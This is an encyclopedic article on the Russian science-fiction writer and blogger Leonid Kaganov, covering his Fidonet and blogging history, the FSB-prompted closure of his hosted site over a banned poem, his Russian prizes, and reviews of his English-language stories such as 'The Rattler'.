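# Leonid Kaganov: Russian science-fiction writer, humorist, programmer and blogger

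## Training, programming, comedy writing and the blog

Leonid Kaganov (Леонид Каганов) is a Russian science fiction and comedy writer who also programs. He was one of the first bloggers on the RuNet, the Russian-language internet, where he goes by Lleo. His translator, Alex Shvartsman (2021), in *New publication*, announced his first story in English under the name Leonid Kaganov and described him as a popular writer from St. Petersburg. But Shvartsman (2025), in *“The Rattler” is an Asimov’s Readers’ Award Finalist*, called him Leo Kaganov.

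Before blogs existed, Kaganov was active on Fidonet, a network of dial-up bulletin boards popular in Russia in the 1990s. Its users exchanged messages and texts in themed discussion areas, and their computers phoned each other by modem to send and collect them. In the 2000s, LiveJournal, a blogging service started by the American programmer Brad Fitzpatrick in 1999, became a main venue for Russian-language public writing. Kaganov keeps a self-hosted blog, running it on a site and software he controls instead of on a company's platform under its rules, as LiveJournal authors do.

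Russian science fiction also has convention prizes, which matter for Kaganov's career as a writer. At some fan and writers' conventions the members vote for the winners, which shows how popular a story is with the people who attend. Other conventions use a jury, whose choice may owe more to the taste of a few judges.

### Fidonet and comedy

In 2011, when Kaganov was 39, the citizen-journalism site Global Voices described him as a science-fiction writer and comedy scriptwriter who had been around for the dawn of the RuNet. He had moderated two Fidonet discussion areas that the site called legendary, OBEC.PACTET and SU.KASHENKO.LOCAL. The first name is written in Latin capitals that look like the Cyrillic for "oats are growing". The second refers to Kashchenko, a name Russians use as shorthand for a psychiatric hospital.

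In a later interview with Media.am, an Armenian site about the media, Kaganov, a former Fidonet moderator, spoke fondly of how the network kept order. Every member had a number and a "boss" who answered for that member's conduct. The network had a procedure for settling disputes, and anyone who did something unacceptable lost access. Nobody was anonymous, but he said nobody complained that Fidonet was not free.

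Media.am credits Kaganov with several books, songs, television programs and films, but gives no titles, dates or co-writers. Neither outlet covers his education or his jobs as a programmer.

### The website and its rules

Kaganov says his website went live in 1996, three years before LiveJournal opened. According to Global Voices, the Russian search company Yandex ranked his blog 27th in influence in 2011, when its address was lleo.aha.ru. Kaganov told Media.am that the blog had been among the three most visited on Yandex, with 10,000 visitors, but he did not say what period that count covered.

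A good post took Kaganov about five hours. It might look like five pictures and a few lines, he said, but someone has to think it all through and write it. He used this to explain why readers in Russia were moving from blogs to social networks, which require only one click. As more people came online, he argued, a smaller share of them wrote for a living, and someone coming home from a factory shift will not write a long article as skilfully as a journalist with ten years' experience.

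He moderates comments strictly and told the interviewer that his blog "is not a debate club." He believes that readers who see insults under a post feel encouraged to add their own. He removes political and commercial advertising, as well as abuse of his friends or people he respects, but keeps thoughtful comments even when he disagrees with them. After two or three days he closes the discussion, because by then newcomers who have not read the thread are raising points he has already answered. He promises to read every comment, including those he does not publish.

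Kaganov does not want online anonymity abolished, although he counts himself among those who suffer from it. Groups of anonymous visitors foul his comments because they know that nobody will find them, and he admits that this makes him miss Fidonet. But he says anonymity is the only option for some people who have information they would be afraid to publish under their own names, and he doubts that ending it would do him any good.

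### The banned poem, 2009 to 2011

The blog's best-documented posts concern an antisemitic poem that Kaganov quoted in 2009 from the Russian Ministry of Justice's list of "extremist" materials, which nobody may distribute. He told Media.am that he posted the poem because it was on the list, and that he had been surprised that his country had forbidden literature at all. According to Global Voices, he mocked the poem and its author, then asked his readers whether other countries ban poems, whether a blogger may quote a banned one, and what a person has to do to get his own poems banned by the Ministry of Justice.

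The last question is a joke, but it is also the best argument in the post. If officials can ban a poem, they must have some test for doing so, and Kaganov was asking what it was. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) called the procedure for identifying extremist materials nontransparent and warned that it could allow removals for political reasons.

Kaganov's hosting company, Zenon N.S.P., then wrote to him that the Federal Security Service (FSB) was concerned about the page. He took the poem down as requested and put up a parody in its place. The first letters of the parody's lines mocked the request by spelling out "What's the problem, it's a different poem".

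Several months later Zenon contacted Kaganov again and said that the FSB had ordered the page removed. No document confirming such an order is public, so the claim rests on what the company told him. Zenon did not want a conflict with the FSB, so it gave him a copy of the site's data and stopped hosting him. On May 27, 2011, he registered lleo.me, which he hosted with the German company Hetzner. The old address redirected visitors there from the next day.

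Kaganov gave a shorter version in the Media.am interview, by his own reckoning about three years after the closure. He said the security services found the poem two years after he posted it and asked the provider to remove it, and the provider removed the entire site to protect itself. This version omits the first warning and the parody. The 2011 account is fuller and dates from much closer to the events. It also makes the provider look somewhat better, since Zenon preserved his archive.

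Zenon had reason to be nervous. Freedom House notes that Russia punished providers for hosting listed materials, and the list grew from 748 items in January 2011 to 1,066 a year later. Days before the site moved, the interior minister had reported to President Medvedev 208 investigations of extremist publications online, 54 criminal cases and 47 closed websites. Old posts could also lead to prosecution. Global Voices describes a February 2011 case against another internet user over a message-board comment from 2005 that quoted *Mein Kampf*. The comment was older than the ban on the book, but prosecutors argued that its author had been distributing forbidden material for as long as it stayed online. By that reasoning, a post from 2009 was still an offense in 2011. The user won in the first court, and the prosecutors appealed.

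Kaganov reported no charges and told Media.am that the authorities had never called him. He also said that Russia had no strict online censorship, since no law obliged providers to report on their users. That is hard to reconcile with what happened to his own site. His name was on the blog, so the FSB did not need anyone to report on him, and it could act against the site through a company that had something to lose.

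Hosting his own blog gave Kaganov only partial protection. LiveJournal could block its users, and Kaganov mentioned a fellow writer whom its abuse team had blocked for reposting someone else's poem. No blogging platform could block Kaganov, but his site still ran on another company's servers. Moving the site abroad put it beyond the easy reach of the Russian authorities. Global Voices called this "virtual emigration" and pointed out that it works only while Russians can reach foreign sites, and that a state-controlled "sovereign internet" would cut such authors off from their readers.

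Kaganov told the story in a post at the new address in May 2011. He wrote that politics and business had never interested him, that he had always been a patriot of Russia, and that his only concerns were elves and Sirius, a star common in science-fiction jokes. One commenter replied with a Russian saying that if you take no interest in politics, politics will take an interest in you. Global Voices agreed that the blog had never been political (he had often made fun of blogs that were) and found the affair even stranger because Kaganov is of Jewish origin.

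In the Media.am interview, Kaganov said he was writing "quite drastic things" and was in a very anti-government mood because he disliked what was happening in Russia. He had not joined the radicals who wanted Putin put on trial, but thought he might have if the authorities had given him more trouble.

### Software and hardware

Kaganov probably also wrote the blog's software, though the evidence is indirect. *lleoblog* is a free package for running a diary or website, written mainly in JavaScript and PHP, with a MySQL database. Another user's copy on the code-sharing site GitHub does not list Kaganov as the author. But the package carries his online name, and the sample server settings in its instructions are for lleo.me, so whoever wrote the instructions was very likely running that site.

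The installation instructions read like the notes of a programmer who built a tool for himself and then shared it. The new owner copies the files to a server, fills in the database password and opens an installation page. Every visitor has administrator powers at this point, according to a warning with three exclamation marks. To fix this, the owner enters a dummy administrator number in the settings file, opens a "Personal Card" on the site to find the number the program has assigned them, and replaces the dummy number with it. A yellow ball in the corner of the screen confirms that it worked. Users of commercial blogging services don't have to do any of this, but the services keep the administrator powers.

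Kaganov's GitHub profile, which links to lleo.me, also lists a hardware project that connects the Microsoft SideWinder Precision Racing Wheel, an old steering wheel for driving games, to a computer through a small programmable chip, the ESP32-S3. The chip can act as a USB device, according to *USB Device Driver* by its manufacturer, Espressif, so the computer can treat the wheel as an ordinary USB controller.

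## Fiction in Russian, its prizes and its reception

Kaganov won his first prizes for short stories. The earliest of his well-documented stories, *Predator's Epos* (Эпос хищника), dates from 2001. The Moscow publisher AST then published *Switching* (Коммутация), a collection dated 2002. The story *Khomka* (Хомка, a pet name for a hamster) opens a 2003 collection from the St. Petersburg publisher Amfora. The story collection *Academician Pokhel's Day* (День академика Похеля) won a prize for 2004. His novel *Lena Squatter and the Paragon of Vengeance* (Лена Сквоттер и парагон возмездия) appeared around 2010.

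### *Predator's Epos*

Kaganov wrote *Predator's Epos* in a hurry for a short-story contest. The set theme was a knight who goes to rescue a princess from a dragon. He moved the story into space and replaced the dragon with an alien scholar, who compares human epics with those of other species and tries to work out human ethics from the differences.

This only works if you can tell a species' morals from its stories about heroes, which show whom it admires and whom it thinks a hero may kill. The contest theme is good evidence of those morals. People hear the tale of the knight as a story about courage, but a non-human reader has no particular reason to take the knight's side.

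### The prizes

Kaganov won at least six science-fiction prizes in three years. A single prize need not mean much, because there were so many. Several dozen appeared in Russia in the early 1990s, according to *Литературные премии по фантастике* ("Literary Prizes for Science Fiction"), Goganova's guide to the winners from 1990 to 2007, compiled for the Russian State Library.

| Year | Prize | Who chose | Work |
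|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Start, for a first book (Aelita festival, Yekaterinburg) | Science-fiction fan clubs | *Switching* |
| 2002 | Zvezdny Most ("Star Bridge"), best first book (Kharkiv, Ukraine) | Everyone at the festival | *Switching* |
| 2002 | Interpresscon, best first book | Convention members, by secret ballot | *Switching* |
| 2004 | Bronze Snail, short fiction | The writer Boris Strugatsky, alone | *Khomka* |
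| 2004 | Interpresscon, short fiction | Convention members, by secret ballot | *Khomka* |
| 2004 | *Mir Fantastiki* magazine, best Russian collection | Its editors and contributors | *Academician Pokhel's Day* |

The three prizes for *Switching* are the most impressive part of the table. From 1999, when Zvezdny Most began, until 2007, no other book won all three, and only one, Alan Kubatiev's *Wind and Death* (Ветер и смерть), won two. The three electorates were separate and usually disagreed, though some fans may have voted in more than one contest. In Kharkiv, the debut prize had gone to a novel in each of the previous three years.

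The dates in the table seem inconsistent because Interpresscon honors work from the previous year and *Switching* is dated 2002. The most likely explanation is that AST had the book on sale by the end of 2001 with a 2002 date on it. That would also fit the rules in Kharkiv, where the 2002 prizes covered books first published after September 1, 2001.

In 2004 Kaganov's story *Khomka* won both the Interpresscon prize, which was decided by vote, and the Bronze Snail, whose only juror was Boris Strugatsky. *Russia*, in the English-language Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, credits Strugatsky and his brother Arkady with leading Soviet science fiction for three decades and writing the best of it. He and the Interpresscon voters seldom agreed about short fiction. From 1993 to 2007 they chose the same story in the same year only three times, in 1994, 2000 and 2004. But the prizes were connected. Interpresscon's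 founders, Andrei Nikolaev and Alexander Sidorovich, had set up the Bronze Snail with Strugatsky, and in 2004 the Interpresscon voters gave their prize for best novel to Strugatsky under his pen name, S. Vititsky.

Each February, the staff of the magazine *Mir Fantastiki* chose the best books of the past year from those they had reviewed, so the prize reflects only their view. It came without a trophy, because the magazine didn't hand out physical prizes until 2008.

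### *Lena Squatter and the Paragon of Vengeance*

The heroine of Kaganov's novel is neither attractive nor good. Her one advantage is that she reasons better than the people around her, and she uses it to get ahead in Moscow's corrupt corporate politics. She gets people fired for talking back, gives and takes bribes, and manipulates men so ruthlessly that one attempts suicide.

Lena uses well-known ideas from philosophy and popular science against other people. One is Pascal's Wager, the argument of the 17th-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal that it makes sense to live as a believer even if God's existence is uncertain, because the possible reward is infinite and what the believer gives up is finite. Another is evolutionary psychology, which explains human behavior by what helped our ancestors survive and have children.

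Then Lena finds the perfect boyfriend, and her plans backfire. She has made a badly thought-out wish to an "unfriendly" "genie AI", a machine that grants wishes like a fairy-tale genie but does not share human aims and will not protect people from what they ask for. To save the world from the result, she has to kill her boyfriend and then herself.

One reader objected that if rational people are supposed to win, it is strange for the heroine, Lena, to lose. But she loses at a point where she did not think carefully enough, so the ending is a weaker argument against rationality than it seems. She is very good at getting what she wants, but a genie makes that skill worthless by getting everything for her. She still has to decide what to ask for, which is the one task she has neglected.

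Another reader, who had just finished the book, compared it with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. This reader thought Kaganov portrayed an explicitly rationalist hero better, praised the detail and believability of Lena's schemes, and found the book more powerful than anything by Yudkowsky. The two books have somewhat different aims, however, since Yudkowsky wanted to teach his readers to reason like Harry and Kaganov presumably did not intend Lena's behavior as an example to follow.

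The same reader doubted that the novel would ever appear in English and turned down a request to translate it, partly because it would take weeks of full-time work. Somebody else wrote to Kaganov about a translation but had not heard back when others asked for news.

### Readers who were used to free stories

When Kaganov finished *Lena Squatter*, he wrote on his blog that its sales would determine whether he could write novels full time or would have to earn his living as a programmer, with little time left for fiction. He asked everyone who planned to read the book to buy it on paper instead of downloading a pirated copy.

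The appeal got a mixed reception, even though Kaganov tried to answer every concern in advance and replied to many of the comments. This was probably in part because he had let people read his earlier stories for free, and an audience drawn by free work may resent a request for money. One commenter defended such readers, arguing that although a single book is cheap, buying every cheap book whose author asks nicely would be expensive. That is a fair point about readers' budgets, but it doesn't help a writer who needs to be paid. By one fan's account, the book still sold better than the publisher's low forecast, and a second printing was on the way.

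### Standing in Russian science fiction

The same fan considered *Predator's Epos* one of Kaganov's best works but was less keen on his longer fiction, which felt "watered down". The fan thought Kaganov was best at writing short stories to a tight deadline, but had not yet read *Lena Squatter* and admitted that he might have improved as a novelist.

All six prizes went to stories or collections of stories, which gives this opinion some support. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Goganova's account ends in 2007, before *Lena Squatter* came out. The prizes also show that by his early thirties Kaganov had impressed fans, a magazine's critics and the most respected living writer in the field.

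The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's survey of Russia, last updated in July 2025, does not mention Kaganov, though it describes two of the prizes he won, Start and the Bronze Snail. He is also not among the 14 writers it gives as examples of those whose work has appeared in English since the 1990s. One of the 14 is Fedor Berezin, who won the Kharkiv debut prize the year before Kaganov did.

Any short survey has to leave out many writers, so Kaganov's absence should not be read as a verdict on him. Shvartsman said that his own "A Brief History of Russian Science Fiction", which the American magazine *Clarkesworld* published in May 2021, was too brief to do more than scratch the surface of more than a century. The encyclopedia's survey also leaves out Sergei Lukyanenko, the author of the international bestseller *Night Watch*. His novel *Spectrum* won the top prizes at Zvezdny Most and Interpresscon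 in 2003, as well as the Bronze Snail.

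## Publication in English since 2021

About ten years before an English-language magazine published Kaganov's fiction, members of an online forum about rationality tried to find a translator for *Lena Squatter*. One member, fascinated by the idea of a foreign novel with a genie AI, asked the Russian-speaking reader who had recommended it what a week of work would cost. That reader had already refused, partly because of the book's length and partly because they thought Russians generally translate badly into English and a native English speaker who knew Russian should do it. Another fan offered to try a short story or a blog post instead. One member emailed Kaganov, got no answer and decided not to write again.

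Kaganov eventually reached English readers through short stories translated by Alex Shvartsman, a Brooklyn writer with several novels in English. According to StoryBundle's *Unidentified Funny Objects 10*, Shvartsman has written more than 150 stories and translations. Shvartsman (2025) recalled in *Black Hole Heart Release Day!* that he spent over five years editing *Future Science Fiction Digest*, a magazine focused on fiction from outside English-speaking countries.

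### "I'm Feeling Lucky"

The American magazine *Clarkesworld* published "I'm Feeling Lucky" in July 2021. Shvartsman called it Kaganov's first publication in English. Shvartsman had been trying to get into the magazine himself for a decade, and it was the first he ever submitted a story to, in 2010.

In *"I'm Feeling Lucky" by Leonid Kaganov*, Naik explains that the hero comes from a world where people can jump forward in time through "temporal clips". Many of them have rushed into the future expecting to find a better world ready for them, without considering that it might be worse or that the jumps themselves might be spoiling it.

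Leaving could do that because a better future needs people to build it in the years between. One person who skips those years loses nothing, because everyone else is still at work. The odds get worse as more people leave. If millions do, much of the work doesn't get done, and those who arrive to a disappointing world have a reason to jump again. This matters less if only a few people leave, or if those who leave were contributing little. The title probably refers to the Google button that takes you straight to the first search result without showing you the others.

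Naik raced through the story, then read it a second time for the details.

### "The Rattler"

Kaganov's second story in English, "The Rattler", appeared in the May/June 2024 issue of the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*. It is a novelette, which in English-language science-fiction awards means a story of 7,500 to 17,500 words.

In *Asimov's, May/June 2024*, written for the review magazine Tangent, Silverwolf describes a Kaganov story about something that has arrived on Earth and may be a living creature or a machine. About once a second it kills a random person anywhere on the planet, and it immediately kills anybody who tries to attack it. A television crew interviews a professor who has an idea for defeating it, and he dies just for talking about it. According to Beeman (2025), in *Reviewing the 39th Annual Readers' Award Finalists from Asimov's Science Fiction*, the crew works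 for a regional station and struggles to cover the killer, called the Rattler, while other media spin stories about it and society gets used to it.

The Rattler kills one person a second, or about 31.5 million people a year. That is roughly 0.4% of 8 billion, and at that rate it would take about 250 years to kill everyone. Short SF Reviews' *The Rattler by Leonid Kaganov* puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and the time at more than 200 years, which looks like the same calculation rounded down.

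Both versions leave out births. The world now has about 130 million births and a little over 60 million deaths a year, so its population could lose another 31.5 million people annually and still grow. The Rattler would kill more people than heart disease and strokes do, but at current birth rates it would not wipe out humanity.

The people in the story have settled into what Short SF Reviews calls a "defeatist complacency", trying not to attract attention and hoping for the best. A person's chance of being the Rattler's victim is about 1 in 93,000 on any given day and about 18% over 50 years. Someone with 100 friends and relatives would lose one of them every two and a half years on average.

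### Why nobody attacks

A person who attacks the Rattler alone faces certain death instead of a 0.4% yearly risk of being killed by it, and does it no harm. But for humanity as a whole, a successful attack that killed 1,000 people would make up for those deaths in 17 minutes, because the Rattler kills that many people in that time anyway.

Everyone benefits if the attack succeeds, including those who stay at home, so you do better to let others carry it out. If it is going to fail, joining it is suicide. Your decision affects the outcome only if you happen to tip the balance, and in a large crowd you almost certainly won't. So a person who cares only about staying alive will wait, and if everyone is like that, the killing continues.

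The story discusses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a well-known puzzle, a guard with a single bullet faces a hundred prisoners. He can hold them back by promising to shoot the first one who moves, as long as nobody is willing to go first. The Rattler is in an even stronger position because it stops choosing victims at random when someone threatens it, so anyone who tries to organize the others is likely to die before they can act.

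None of the reviewers explains why a mob could win. Presumably the Rattler can only kill so fast. Suppose that it can kill one attacker a second, and that a crowd needs a minute to overwhelm it:

| People in the crowd | Each attacker's chance of dying | Time at home that carries the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | About 230 years |
| 1,000 | 6% | About 16 years |
| 15,000 | 0.4% | About a year |
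| 100,000 | 0.06% | About eight weeks |

On these assumptions, joining a crowd of more than 15,000 is safer than living with the Rattler for another year. Even a timid person might then agree to go, but only if he believed that the other 15,000 would come and that they needed him.

### The cowardice device

In *A.C. Wise Reviews Short Fiction*, written for the science-fiction magazine *Locus*, Wise says that after talking to the professor, the news crew concludes it has to trick a mob into overwhelming the Rattler. The crew will pretend to have technology that can broadcast anyone's cowardice to the whole world, so that shame drives people to put humanity ahead of their own safety.

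The pretended device doesn't have to work to change people's behavior. People who believe in it expect a penalty for staying at home, which used to have none. Someone who would accept a 1% risk of death to avoid worldwide disgrace should now be willing to join a crowd of 6,000. Believers will also assume that their neighbors believe in the device and will come. A bigger crowd means a smaller risk for each person, which gives more people a reason to join.

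One reader of the story wrote in *An anthology of reader's choices from Asimov's from 2024* (books.solarpunk.moe) that stopping the Rattler takes "a collective (cowardly) action". This describes the plan well, because people who are afraid of the Rattler can still charge at it if they are more afraid of what everyone will think of them.

The psychology is believable. During the First World War, women in Britain tried to shame men into enlisting by handing white feathers, a symbol of cowardice, to those who were not in uniform. Men who gave in often faced a much greater risk than the Rattler's 0.4% a year.

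The plan has several weak points, though. Anyone who sees through the trick can stay at home without consequences, so the crew has to fool a huge audience without anyone revealing the secret. Shame also depends on most other people behaving well. If the device seemed likely to expose four billion cowards, being one of them would not be very embarrassing. Only people who can reach the Rattler can attack it, so those who live nearby take the risk for everyone else.

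The hardest thing to explain is why the Rattler would let it happen. The Rattler killed the professor for describing a way to defeat it, and the crew now has to carry out that idea in public. This can only work if the Rattler is slower to see the danger in a false story about cowardice than in a professor's theory.

A commenter on Wise's review suggested a sequel in which the aliens decide that broadcasting people's fears is a good idea and supply a real system, and people learn to cope with it. It seems likely that people would, and this would be a serious problem for a permanent system of shaming, though not for the news crew, whose trick only needs to work once.

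### The message for Ukraine

Shvartsman reveals in his afterword to the story that the text contains a hidden message of support for Ukraine, according to both Silverwolf and Short SF Reviews. Silverwolf called the message "remarkably brave". Neither source quotes it or explains how Kaganov hid it. He had earlier used an acrostic in a parody on his blog to mock the request to remove a banned poem, but he may have used a different method here.

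Silverwolf suggested reading the plot as an allegory of how people might deal with powerful oppressors. Short SF Reviews saw it as a commentary on how people can overcome a powerful enemy by joining forces, and thought the commentary improved the story despite being "less-than-subtle".

The allegory fits a dictatorship better than an invasion. A government that cannot arrest everyone can stay in power by punishing every organizer and some other people at random, because each citizen then waits for others to act first. A country under invasion has an army and a government to organize its defense. In Ukraine's case, the allegory may better fit its allies, if each holds back to see what the others will contribute.

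The solution is also somewhat uncomfortable, because the heroes save the world with tactics that oppressive governments use too. They deceive the public on television and threaten to expose anyone who doesn't go along.

### Reviews and the readers' poll

The critics disagreed about how good "The Rattler" is. Wise was interested in its treatment of crowds and of how people react when they feel judged, but recommended two other stories from the issue instead. Silverwolf found the situation intriguing but "highly artificial", and thought this weakened the story's impact.

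That is a fair complaint, since the plot needs a killer who kills at a steady rate, can strike anywhere in the world and overlooks one particular trick. But removing the complications of real life makes it easier to see why sensible people get stuck, which is why game theory puzzles are usually just as contrived. Whether this spoils the story probably depends on how much you enjoy the puzzle.

Short SF Reviews enjoyed it and gave it a rating of 4, although most of the story consists of people discussing theories and making plans. Beeman liked it even more, calling it "Intense and cerebral" and rating it above the other four novelettes in the final of the *Asimov's* Readers' Award, though he considered this the weakest set of finalists he had seen from the magazine. The reader at books.solarpunk.moe named eight authors whose stories stood out among the finalists. The list did not include Kaganov,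 but it did include Sean McMullen, whose novelette Beeman had rated "Poor".

The award is an annual poll in which the magazine's readers choose the best stories it published that year. The top five works in each category are the finalists, which Asimov's lists alphabetically before it announces the winners. In December 2024, Shvartsman (2024) especially encouraged people to read "The Rattler" and one other story before the awards season, noting in *2024 Publication Summary & Award Eligibility* that both were available online. On March 28, 2025, Shvartsman announced that "The Rattler" was a finalist.

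"The Rattler" came second to Naomi Kritzer's "The Four Sisters Overlooking the Sea", according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Asimov's Reader Poll 2025* (2025). Kaganov finished ahead of James Van Pelt, Ray Nayler and McMullen. This is a strong result for an author with only one earlier story in English, although the poll covers only stories published in *Asimov's*.

### The graphic novel and "Opacity"

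The comic artist UncleWind has been turning "The Rattler" into a graphic novel and posting the chapters online, free to read, in English and Russian. The English version has two editions, one for adults, with blood and gore, and one for readers aged 16 and over, with less prominent blood. In *The Rattler Graphic Novel*, Shvartsman (November 2025) explained that the English text follows his translation and that he had been helping where the comic needed new or slightly different words. He supposed this was his first credit for translating a comic book.

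Kaganov's third story in English, "Opacity", is a comedy. Shvartsman announced it in September 2025 for *Unidentified Funny Objects 10*, the latest in a series of humorous science-fiction and fantasy anthologies that he edits. The book came out in May 2026, with nearly 1,000 copies ordered in advance. Shvartsman (2026) wrote in *Unidentified Funny Objects 10 is published!* that this might make it the series' strongest launch so far. "Opacity" is the only one of the 24 stories with a credited translator. *Clarkesworld* and *Asimov's* had accepted Shvartsman's translations of Kaganov, but this time Shvartsman was both translator and editor, so the sale is weaker evidence of how other editors see Kaganov.

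The hero, Matvey, is divorced but still has to live with his former wife in Moscow. At her urging, he asks an AI how to get money without working, and it tells him to advertise an invisibility cloak. The product suits this plan because a photograph of a working cloak would show nothing. Word spreads on social media, the cloak starts to make real money, and problems follow.

The publisher promises "No AI!" and only "organic, locally-sourced human authors" in its description of the anthology (Schweitzer Online, *Unidentified Funny Objects 10*, 2026). Rothman noted in a review for Tangent (*Unidentified Funny Objects 10, edited by Alex Shvartsman*) that humor doesn't always survive translation, but found "Opacity" still funny in English and loved its final twist.
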